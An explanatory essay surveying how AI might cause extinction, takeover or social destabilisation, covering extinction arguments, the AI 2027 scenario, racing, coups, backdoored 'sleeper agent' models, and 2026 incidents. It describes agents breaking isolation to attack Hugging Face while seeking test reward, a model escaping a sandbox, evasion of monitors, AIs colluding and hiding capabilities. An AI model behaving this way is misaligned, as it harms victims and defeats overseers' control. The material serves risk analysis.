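Jones's and Bostrom's models include a probability that AI kills everyone, but they do not depend on how it would happen. The mechanism matters because many disasters that people call extinction would leave survivors. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), for example, classifies events in which AI leads to the death of "all or almost all" humans. If one person in 10,000 survived, about 830,000 people would remain, probably enough to continue the species.

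### What extinction would require

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain each step that leads to it, because evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. A cyberattack that blacked out a continent would show that AI can do enormous damage, but not that it can kill farmers who never had electricity. Four conditions have to hold together:

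- An AI system, or a person using one, aims at extinction or pursues something else that makes the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect.
- It has means that can kill people almost everywhere.
- The danger persists until no group large enough to recover is left, even if the disaster destroys much of the infrastructure that AI runs on.
- People fail to notice the threat in time, or fail to stop it.

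The four conditions are not independent, since a system clever enough to acquire the means to cause extinction would probably also be good at hiding its plans. Multiplying their separate probabilities can therefore make extinction look much less likely than it is. For example, if each condition had a 50 per cent chance of holding, this method would give about a 6 per cent chance that all four hold.

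Disempowerment requires far less, since survivors do not prevent it.

### Why a misaligned superintelligence might remove humans

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case for extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

One argument that AI could cause human extinction starts with how companies train it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), engineers start with billions of random numbers, which an automatic process repeatedly adjusts to make good answers more likely. They do not design the model's behaviour piece by piece, and nobody can predict from the finished numbers how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

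The argument next holds that training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals. A goal here is a pattern of behaviour and requires no feelings. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them, but always steers towards a win. *The Problem*, a similar argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claims that the ability to complete long projects despite obstacles is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. Companies want that ability because it is useful.

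Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that the goals will differ from those the developers intended. Human ancestors evolved a taste for sweetness because it led them to energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and provides no energy. Similarly, training that rewards an AI for pleasing people may give it some other goal that merely led it to please people during training. Once the AI has more power, it may find a better way to satisfy that goal than pleasing people.

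According to MIRI, a system with almost any such goal would have two reasons to remove humans. People use land, energy and other resources that the system could use for something else, and they might build a second superintelligence with different goals, which would be a dangerous rival. MIRI also argues that if the system's industry kept doubling, the heat and waste could make the Earth uninhabitable within months, even if the system had no interest in killing people.

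The last step in the argument is that humans would lose. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than normal and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Physical experiments would slow them down, but they could plan each one carefully and use very small machines, which operate faster than human-sized equipment. A superintelligence would also hide its abilities until it was sure of winning.

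This argument covers all four conditions for extinction: the system would have a motive, it would invent the means, its own factories would replace the people who maintained it, and, for reasons the argument gives, nobody would stop it in time. The argument's weakness is that every step has to hold for a kind of system that nobody has built.

### Whether AI would pursue goals so single-mindedly

Today's AI systems do misbehave, but not in the way this argument predicts for superintelligence. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that systems try to appear successful, sometimes at the expense of other objectives. It attributes much of this behaviour to a jumble of motivations that worked well in training, and describes a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage as unlikely causes. Amodei made a related argument in 2026, that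 AI models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they learn from, rather than pursuing one narrow goal.

Yudkowsky argues that the number of goals a superintelligence has makes no difference to the danger. One with a hundred goals will use the Earth's resources for all of them, and people will survive only if their survival is one of those goals. This is a good argument if the system always looks for the plan that best achieves its goals. But a system trained to act like a conscientious professional might apply the same habits when it chooses between plans, and never seriously consider one that would kill the people it works for. It is unclear whether such habits would last once AI systems were designing their own successors.

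In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) also objects to the comparison with evolution, because no engineer could pause evolution to test and correct the results, whereas AI companies can test and correct each new model and use it to help align the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests on a system too weak to take over cannot show how a stronger one would behave, just as tests on Earth cannot prove that a spacecraft will work near Mars. Kraus doubts that there will be a sharp break between weak and strong systems. If he is right, a slow takeoff would give developers many chances to learn from small failures.

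The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, causes a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus points out that Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and that nobody suspects AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories might have stopped Sable, as might cheap AI models that monitored its messages.

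MIRI argues that a superintelligence could prepare many attempts to cause human extinction at once and would need only one to work. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance, 22 independent attempts would give it a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. However, a failed attempt might alert people, who could then block the others. Many attempts would therefore help an AI much more if it could make them all in secret or at the same moment.

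### Takeover without extinction

An AI that defeated humanity might still leave people alive. In a discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter guesses that killing all humans would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. If that is right, an AI with even a slight preference for keeping people alive would spare them.

MIRI considers a different reason for an AI to spare humans, the economic principle that a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one. It replies that once people had cars, they stopped trading with horses and slaughtered the surplus, and that the survival of the rest depended on how much people cared about them. The example also supports the view that an AI might spare humans, because tens of millions of horses are still alive, many of them kept for pleasure. But those horses survive at the discretion of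 a stronger species, which is a form of disempowerment.

If the AI is in a hurry, it may have to give up more to spare humanity than the commenter's figure suggests. The commenter notes that industry growing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect, and thinks a takeover has about an even chance of killing billions of people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly predicts that a takeover would kill a large share of humanity but would be unlikely to cause extinction.

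John Clark Levin, writing on the forum LessWrong, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that people would fight back rather than let an expanding industry kill them. Resistance could give an AI a new motive to kill, but only if people could still threaten it. An AI that already controlled weapons and chip factories could prevent both a rebellion and a rival superintelligence without killing everyone.

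### One takeoff with two endings

*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario in which the same takeoff can end in extinction or survival. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates its AI research with a series of systems named Agents, while a Chinese rival follows close behind. In autumn 2027, researchers find strong but inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

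In the "race" ending, the company carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and this successor becomes a trusted adviser to the government. It secretly works with China's AI, which is also misaligned, to arrange a peace treaty that serves the two AIs' interests. Robots take over more and more of the economy. In 2030 the AI decides that people are in its way, kills most of them with biological weapons and uses drones to find the survivors.

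In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside experts, who confirm that it is misaligned. The company shuts it down, returns to an older kind of system whose reasoning people can read, and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Humanity survives and becomes rich, but a very small group controls the most powerful technology in the world.

Agent-4 has the same goals in both endings of AI 2027, which differ because people respond differently to the warning. The race ending also accounts for survivors more carefully than most such stories, because the AI attacks only when robots can run its infrastructure without human help. AI 2027 says that its slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions, and does not recommend it as a plan. A scenario like this can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but each added detail makes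 that exact sequence less likely.

### What RAND concluded about the means

RAND, a research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a more sceptical study in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team asked only whether AI could succeed in killing humanity, not whether it would try. The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining three possible means of extinction.

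| Means | What extinction would demand | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Control over the weapons, and a way to kill people who survived the explosions, fallout and failed harvests | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | The ability to develop and spread them, and then to reach isolated communities | Unclear whether it is a likely extinction risk, but impossible to rule out |
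| Deliberate heating of the planet with powerful industrial gases | Chemical production on a huge scale, hidden from human observers | A true extinction threat, but unclear how AI would contribute |

The team thought that even launching every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. People are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Pathogens were a more plausible threat, but communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. Vermeer believes that the species could eventually recover from a few thousand survivors, so to cause extinction a disaster would have to leave fewer than about one person in two million alive.

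RAND found that an AI using any of these means would need to have the goal of causing extinction, control key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people, and be able to keep operating without them. The last requirement is a serious obstacle today. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team thought the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once a pandemic had killed enough people. An AI that did not care about its own survival could still start the pandemic, but it would not be running afterwards to kill the survivors. Capable robots would remove this obstacle by maintaining the infrastructure without people.

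RAND concluded that extinction by these means is implausible unless somebody intends it, and that even then the obstacles would be large. It also recognised that several means combined might cause extinction even if none would alone, and that a small surviving population could die out in a later natural disaster.

RAND studied dangers that people already understand, so its findings do not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to invent new ones. RAND's requirement of intent also does not apply to MIRI's example of an industry that overheats the planet as a side effect. The study is good evidence that extinction would be hard to achieve with present technology, but weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. However, nobody can check how feasible unknown inventions are, which weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument too.

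Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. Most of these measures would also reduce the background risk, so they make sense even to people who disagree with him about AI.

### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how AI could lead to human extinction without a hostile superintelligence. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI could fill all these roles better and more cheaply, these institutions would have less reason to look after people.

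Humans could lose control to AI gradually, through steps that each seemed sensible. A company that replaced its managers with AI would outcompete one that did not, and a government that relied on AI advice would make faster decisions. People would still have votes and property at first. But companies with automated workforces could lobby for laws that favoured them, and AI-generated media could make those laws popular, so people would find it hard to use one institution to correct another. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and every system did exactly what its user asked.

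The process Kulveit and his colleagues describe could stop at disempowerment. People might live comfortably for centuries while machines made every important decision. Sienicki and Sienicki place the critical point where people lose every realistic way to take back control. Until then, people can still reverse the delegation by replacing the systems or changing the rules.

For humans to go extinct, people would also have to lose the land, energy or food they need to live. This could happen if automated companies and states kept competing for resources and no institution protected the human share. The argument that sparing humans would take few resources is weaker here than in a takeover by one AI because, as Bostrom warned, competitors that use resources for anything but growth may lose ground to the rest. However, people would own much of the economy at the start, and even a small remaining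 share of a vastly larger economy could support them if their property rights lasted.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk involves an abrupt event, such as a takeover by superintelligence, that causes the catastrophe. In an accumulative risk, many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock. In her example, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks, economic disruption and lost trust reinforce one another over many years, and a further crisis then triggers an irreversible collapse.

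This resembles Manheim's fragile world, with AI as one of the main sources of fragility. It is more likely to cause collapse than extinction. For everyone to die, something else, such as a war fought with engineered diseases, would have to kill the survivors or stop them from feeding themselves.

Harms accumulate only if society does not repair them fast enough. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds three units of damage a year and society repairs 10 per cent of the existing damage each year. The total would level off at 30 units, or at 60 if the repair rate fell to 5 per cent. The most dangerous harms may therefore be those that weaken courts, elections and the press, because societies rely on these institutions to notice and correct other problems.

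Different routes to extinction call for different precautions, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Testing a single model may reveal that it can escape or deceive, but is much less useful against harms that arise when many systems interact, or against indirect effects such as political instability after mass unemployment.

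### Whether institutions would have time to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines and retrain workers. Adoption should be slower still in medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill.

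Slow adoption would give institutions time to find and respond to problems. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that power matters more than intelligence, and that people can decide how much power to give AI. People can limit a system's access, monitor it, and install automatic shutoffs. An AI that would destroy the world to make paperclips would have caused trouble in smaller jobs long before anyone trusted it with anything important.

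This expectation is reasonable for a system that is careless but not deceptive. MIRI worries about a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending, and such a system could pass many years of trials. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and reduce. That may be true of systems whose reasoning people can follow, but it is less certain for a superintelligence. They doubt that superintelligence in the usual sense is a useful concept, so much of the disagreement is about whether such a system can exist.

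Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would also not necessarily slow the events in *AI 2027*, where the decisive changes happen inside one company that uses AI to build better AI. The company's need for chips, electricity and experiments could still slow it down, but it would not have to wait for customers to reorganise their work, the delay that held back electric motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against the fast route than against gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if adoption is slow. If machines took over one task after another for fifty years, institutions would have time to object, but each generation might accept the arrangement it grew up with. The extra time would help only if people used it to keep the power to reverse their decisions.

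### AI and the absence of visible aliens

The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed in a 2024 paper that AI could explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. He suggests that AI is a "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for whatever stops lifeless matter from commonly developing into civilisations that spread through space. In Garrett's account, civilisations develop AI well before they can settle several planets, so a disaster on their home planet is enough to end them. He estimates that a technical civilisation typically lasts less than 200 years.

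If new technical civilisations appear in the galaxy at a rate of *b* per year and each remains detectable for *L* years, the average number detectable at any time is *bL*. If one appears every hundred years and each remains detectable for 200 years, there will be about two at a time, and astronomers could easily miss them. If each remains detectable for a million years, there will be about 10,000. A short lifespan would therefore explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations, but so would a very low value of *b*. The "hard steps" that Naudé uses to date the Industrial Revolution would make intelligent life rare without any disaster after it appears.

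AI is also an odd candidate for the filter because a superintelligence that outlived its makers should be visible. If it wanted more resources, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, it could spread through space and build structures that astronomers might detect. An AI that killed its makers would replace one civilisation with another, which would not explain why we see no sign of any.

Garrett's idea could still hold if the machines usually die too, perhaps in a war between rival AIs or because they still need people to maintain them. They would have to last long enough to eliminate every survivor and disappear soon afterwards, and this would have to happen almost every time. If 10,000 civilisations had built superintelligence and only one in a thousand had produced machines that spread, machines from ten civilisations would still be expanding through the galaxy. A collapse that killed people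 and machines together would fit the silence better, though nuclear war or engineered diseases could cause that without AI.

The lack of detected alien activity is not good evidence that AI is safe either. If expanding machines usually take over every planet they reach, no one could evolve on those planets afterwards to observe them, so any species that looks at the sky would be in a region the machines had not yet reached. Because of this survivorship bias, astronomers could see no sign of dangerous superintelligence even if it exists.

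## How a takeoff could destabilise societies, and the signs so far

A takeoff could make civilisation less stable long before any machine could kill everyone. It could push rival states towards war, let a small group seize power, help attackers more than defenders, or produce AI systems that act without anyone's permission. AI could also help people contain each of these dangers, and events in 2026 give some early evidence of how well that is going.

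### Racing and preventive war

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a state that races to build superintelligence. A rival may get there first, the race may start a war, or the winner may lose control of what it has built. Earlier arms races involved the first two dangers, but the third is new and means winning could be as disastrous as losing.

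Racing makes loss of control more likely because safety work takes time, and a state that fears defeat has little time to spare. Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. When there are many developers, the least cautious one may decide for everybody. Suppose ten developers can each release a dangerous system, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40 per cent. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns.

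In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare an AI race with the first atomic test. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of losing control of 10 per cent or more, over 30,000 times higher, believing that falling behind would be worse.

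A race could also cause a war through miscalculation. A government can count an enemy's missiles, but nobody has a reliable way to measure the power of the enemy's AI systems, so both sides might expect to win. The danger would be greatest if one side believed it was about to fall behind for good. AI might take away a rival's ability to retaliate by locating its hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence work. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But a government that wrongly feared them might still attack first.

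Leaders have considered preventive attacks before. After the Second World War the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but never did.

The AI safety researcher Hendrycks and his co-authors, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to build superintelligence alone threatens its rivals, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of a system that could destroy them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project. They could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training process, then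 openly launch cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. No state would make the attempt if it expected this response. Putting a data centre underground would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could still use hackers and insiders.

Whether this deters anyone depends on how much a government expects to lose by carrying out sabotage. Suppose it thinks its rival has a 30 per cent chance of gaining a decisive lead, and that sabotage has an even chance of preventing it. Sabotage then seems worthwhile if the expected losses from it, including the risk of war, are less than 15 per cent of what the government would lose to a dominant rival. Lower expected losses make the threat more credible, but they also make real attacks more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are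 unpredictable, which gives saboteurs cover. However, a government that mistakes sabotage for bad luck will not learn to fear it. Governments may also mistake ordinary failures for sabotage and retaliate against an innocent rival.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless. Many politicians still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them careless about safety but also less likely to start a war over it. That could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan, which was already a possible cause of war between the United States and China, makes much of the world's advanced chips.

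The United States and China may not be in an all-out race now. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. But Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy than there was around nuclear weapons, and no obvious sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. This is only weakly reassuring, because a secret project would leave few public signs, and China might start racing because Americans keep telling it that a race is on.

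Leopold Aschenbrenner, who developed one of the economic models of risk and growth, argued in 2024 that racing could make AI safer because a country with a large lead could use part of it to work on alignment. This assumes that China would let the United States get that far ahead and that the United States would then choose to slow down. It also depends on a long lead, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

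AI could make it easier for rivals to trust each other. Governments resist inspections partly because inspectors may learn their secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether anyone was building a forbidden model there. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Like Shulman's AI-enforced treaty, it works only if both sides can trust the system.

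### Seizing power with AI labour

A small group, rather than a country, might win a race. People who stage a coup normally need soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might have refused.

They describe three ways it could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its systems, which might pass it on to the systems they help build. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents and design weapons. A fast takeoff would make the last method more effective, because a lead of a few months could then mean a very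 large difference in ability.

There has been no such coup, but researchers have shown that developers can hide behaviour in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams looked for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. Three found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. A secret loyalty is therefore technically plausible, and auditors have a better chance of finding one if the company gives them deep access, which a conspirator running the company could deny.

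Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, checking them for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the strongest systems between several institutions. They also want governments to buy from more than one supplier, which helps only if no supplier's systems are powerful enough to seize control by themselves. If a conspirator has an independent 10 per cent chance of corrupting each of three suppliers, a coup that needs all three has a 0.1 per cent chance. A coup that needs only one has a 27 per cent chance, so the country is less safe than it would be with a single supplier, where the chance is 10 per cent.

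Making AI systems obey the law offers limited protection too, because a ruler may change the law before using the army. A system that judged for itself whether a law was legitimate would be harder to misuse but harder to control. Measures that prevent coups can also conflict with measures that prevent racing. One national project with strict security would be easier to supervise than ten competing companies, but it would give very few people control of the strongest AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could create a dictatorship at home.

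### Whether attack outruns defence

AI could also help people with no chance of governing a country do it great harm. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group could do far more harm with AI's help.

They argue that attackers have a natural advantage in biology and in attacks on infrastructure. A pathogen spreads by itself, while a cure takes time to develop, and many viruses still have no cure. Power and water companies often run software that they cannot easily interrupt, so known flaws can remain for years, and an attacker needs only one. Software that is updated often, such as a web browser, is much easier to defend.

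This suggests that the balance depends more on how fast each side can act than on who has the better AI. If attackers take ten months to find a flaw and operators take a year to repair it, the system is exposed for two months. If AI lets attackers find the flaw in one month and repairs still take a year, the exposure grows to eleven months. If AI also cuts the repair time to one month, the exposure disappears.

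AI systems have become much better at finding software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that AI systems could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. By autumn 2026, AI systems were finding previously unknown flaws in widely used programs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI's agents discovered that attackers could exploit Brotli, a common data compression tool, to run their own code on other people's systems.

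The Brotli case supports both sides of the argument. The company that found the flaw reported it, and the tool's developers released a corrected version. But they had already fixed the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it affected security, and had not released the fix. AI helped find the flaw faster, but getting the repair to everyone who needed it still depended on people and organisations, as it does in a water company with old software.

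The evidence from biology is more reassuring but also older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

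The trial is good evidence that being able to ask an AI questions did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in 2025. We can infer little from it about trained biologists or the much more capable models released since. The need for practical skill probably slows attackers for now, though capable laboratory robots would weaken that protection. The delay gives defenders time to improve vaccines, disease detection and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

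### Systems that exceed their authority

An AI system may also do damage that nobody asked for. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability at the time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

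Rendall and colleagues treat the incident as an example of AI systems knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of reward. The incident fits Redwood Research's view that current systems try to look successful, and it can be explained without a long-term plan to gain power. Even so, a trivial purpose does not reduce the harm a break-in does to its victim.

The Hugging Face attack was not unique. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* lists an Australian government portal and several American government pages among the affected sites, and says similar reports have come from other laboratories. The public cannot calculate how often this happens, because it does not know how many tasks the agents performed or how many incidents went unnoticed.

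AI can also help find and repair weaknesses. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its own restricted environments, and they found unknown software flaws and ways to move between systems and reach the internet. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use.

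Two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

These repairs improve containment but do not change what a system tries to do. To change that, developers first have to discover that the system has the wrong goal. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic tested whether AI could help, using the model whose hidden objective the human teams had looked for. A single AI investigator identified the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining many investigations raised this to 42 per cent. This was useful progress, but the answer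 was already known. In a real case, nobody would know whether there was a hidden objective to find, and the auditing system might have the same fault as the system it was checking.

### From present systems to superintelligence

Some of this evidence applies to more capable systems with little adjustment. If today's agents can escape from a restricted environment, a more capable agent with similar motives could probably escape from the same one. Evidence of good behaviour is harder to extend, because it comes from tests of systems too weak to take over, and Yudkowsky and Soares object to relying on such tests.

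Models' motives could also improve or worsen. More capable models may understand their developers' intentions better and break fewer rules by mistake, but they may also hide their violations better. Rendall and colleagues note that leading systems can often tell when somebody is testing them and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

A fall in reported incidents could therefore be misleading. Suppose investigators detect 80 per cent of incidents one year and report 100, so 125 took place. If they detect only 40 per cent the next year and report 60, then 150 took place. The reported total has fallen by 40 per cent while the real total has risen by 20 per cent. Companies could estimate the detection rate by staging violations without telling the people who monitor the systems, then counting how many the monitors catch. But a superintelligence might invent methods that nobody had thought to stage.

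How people respond to these incidents may be a better guide to the future than the incidents themselves, because companies and governments change more slowly than AI models. A company that ignores clear warning signs in a weak system would probably struggle to act on ambiguous ones in a stronger system.

### Whether companies can stop themselves

After the escape in September, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days. It tightened its security and barred internet access before resuming on 1 October. The pause showed that a leading company can stop work at short notice when it knows what went wrong.

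The pause also lasted only eleven days, about 6 per cent of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues attribute to the United States, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. A company that found signs of a hidden goal would have a harder choice, because it might need years of research and would not know in advance how long the research would take.

Voluntary promises, including the White House accord AI companies have accepted, have the same weakness when a pause becomes expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues consider an industry-wide or international moratorium unrealistic without a way to check compliance, partly because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Regulation could ease this pressure within a country by stopping all its companies at once. But the Trump administration has resisted new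 restrictions, and Rendall and colleagues list it among the critics who fear that regulation would help competitors abroad.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Only governments can remove the fear of losing to a foreign rival, and the two that matter most, those of the United States and China, have begun to talk. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Shortly before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said the two sides expected to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other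 directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

An alert channel could be valuable even if it didn't slow AI down. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese government system, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American state. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation, but only if the company noticed the intrusion and told its government, and Beijing believed the warning. A government could also use the channel to disguise a deliberate attack as an accident.

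After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff also reports the Chinese state news agency's more general account, which said Xi had called for the two countries to cooperate so that AI "remains under human control".

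An officer with thirty seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation would count as involved but might not have time to question it. Requiring human involvement would therefore reduce the risk of an automated nuclear launch only if leaders also allowed enough time for judgement. It would offer little protection against a coup, because the person giving the orders could be the one seizing power.

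The AI race continues, and neither leader has agreed to limit development. So far the talks have addressed accidents and misunderstandings. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States would oppose any "globalist" regulation of AI, Veja reports, while Xi emphasised cooperation to prevent risks. The two countries also still disagree over American restrictions on advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

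### A treaty that limits computing power

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a treaty that would go much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until they could do so safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI. The treaty would limit new training by the total number of calculations it requires:

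| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing to train.

Governments could enforce the limit because advanced training requires thousands of specialised chips. They would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through company records, electricity use, intelligence work and informants. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in around four years. A small secret group could therefore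 break the monitoring rules but would struggle to train a model above the prohibited level.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after ten years a developer could achieve with 10²¹ calculations what now takes 10²⁴. The treaty would therefore also restrict some AI research, which is much easier to hide than a large data centre. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They think joint safety research might succeed even if other agreements fail.

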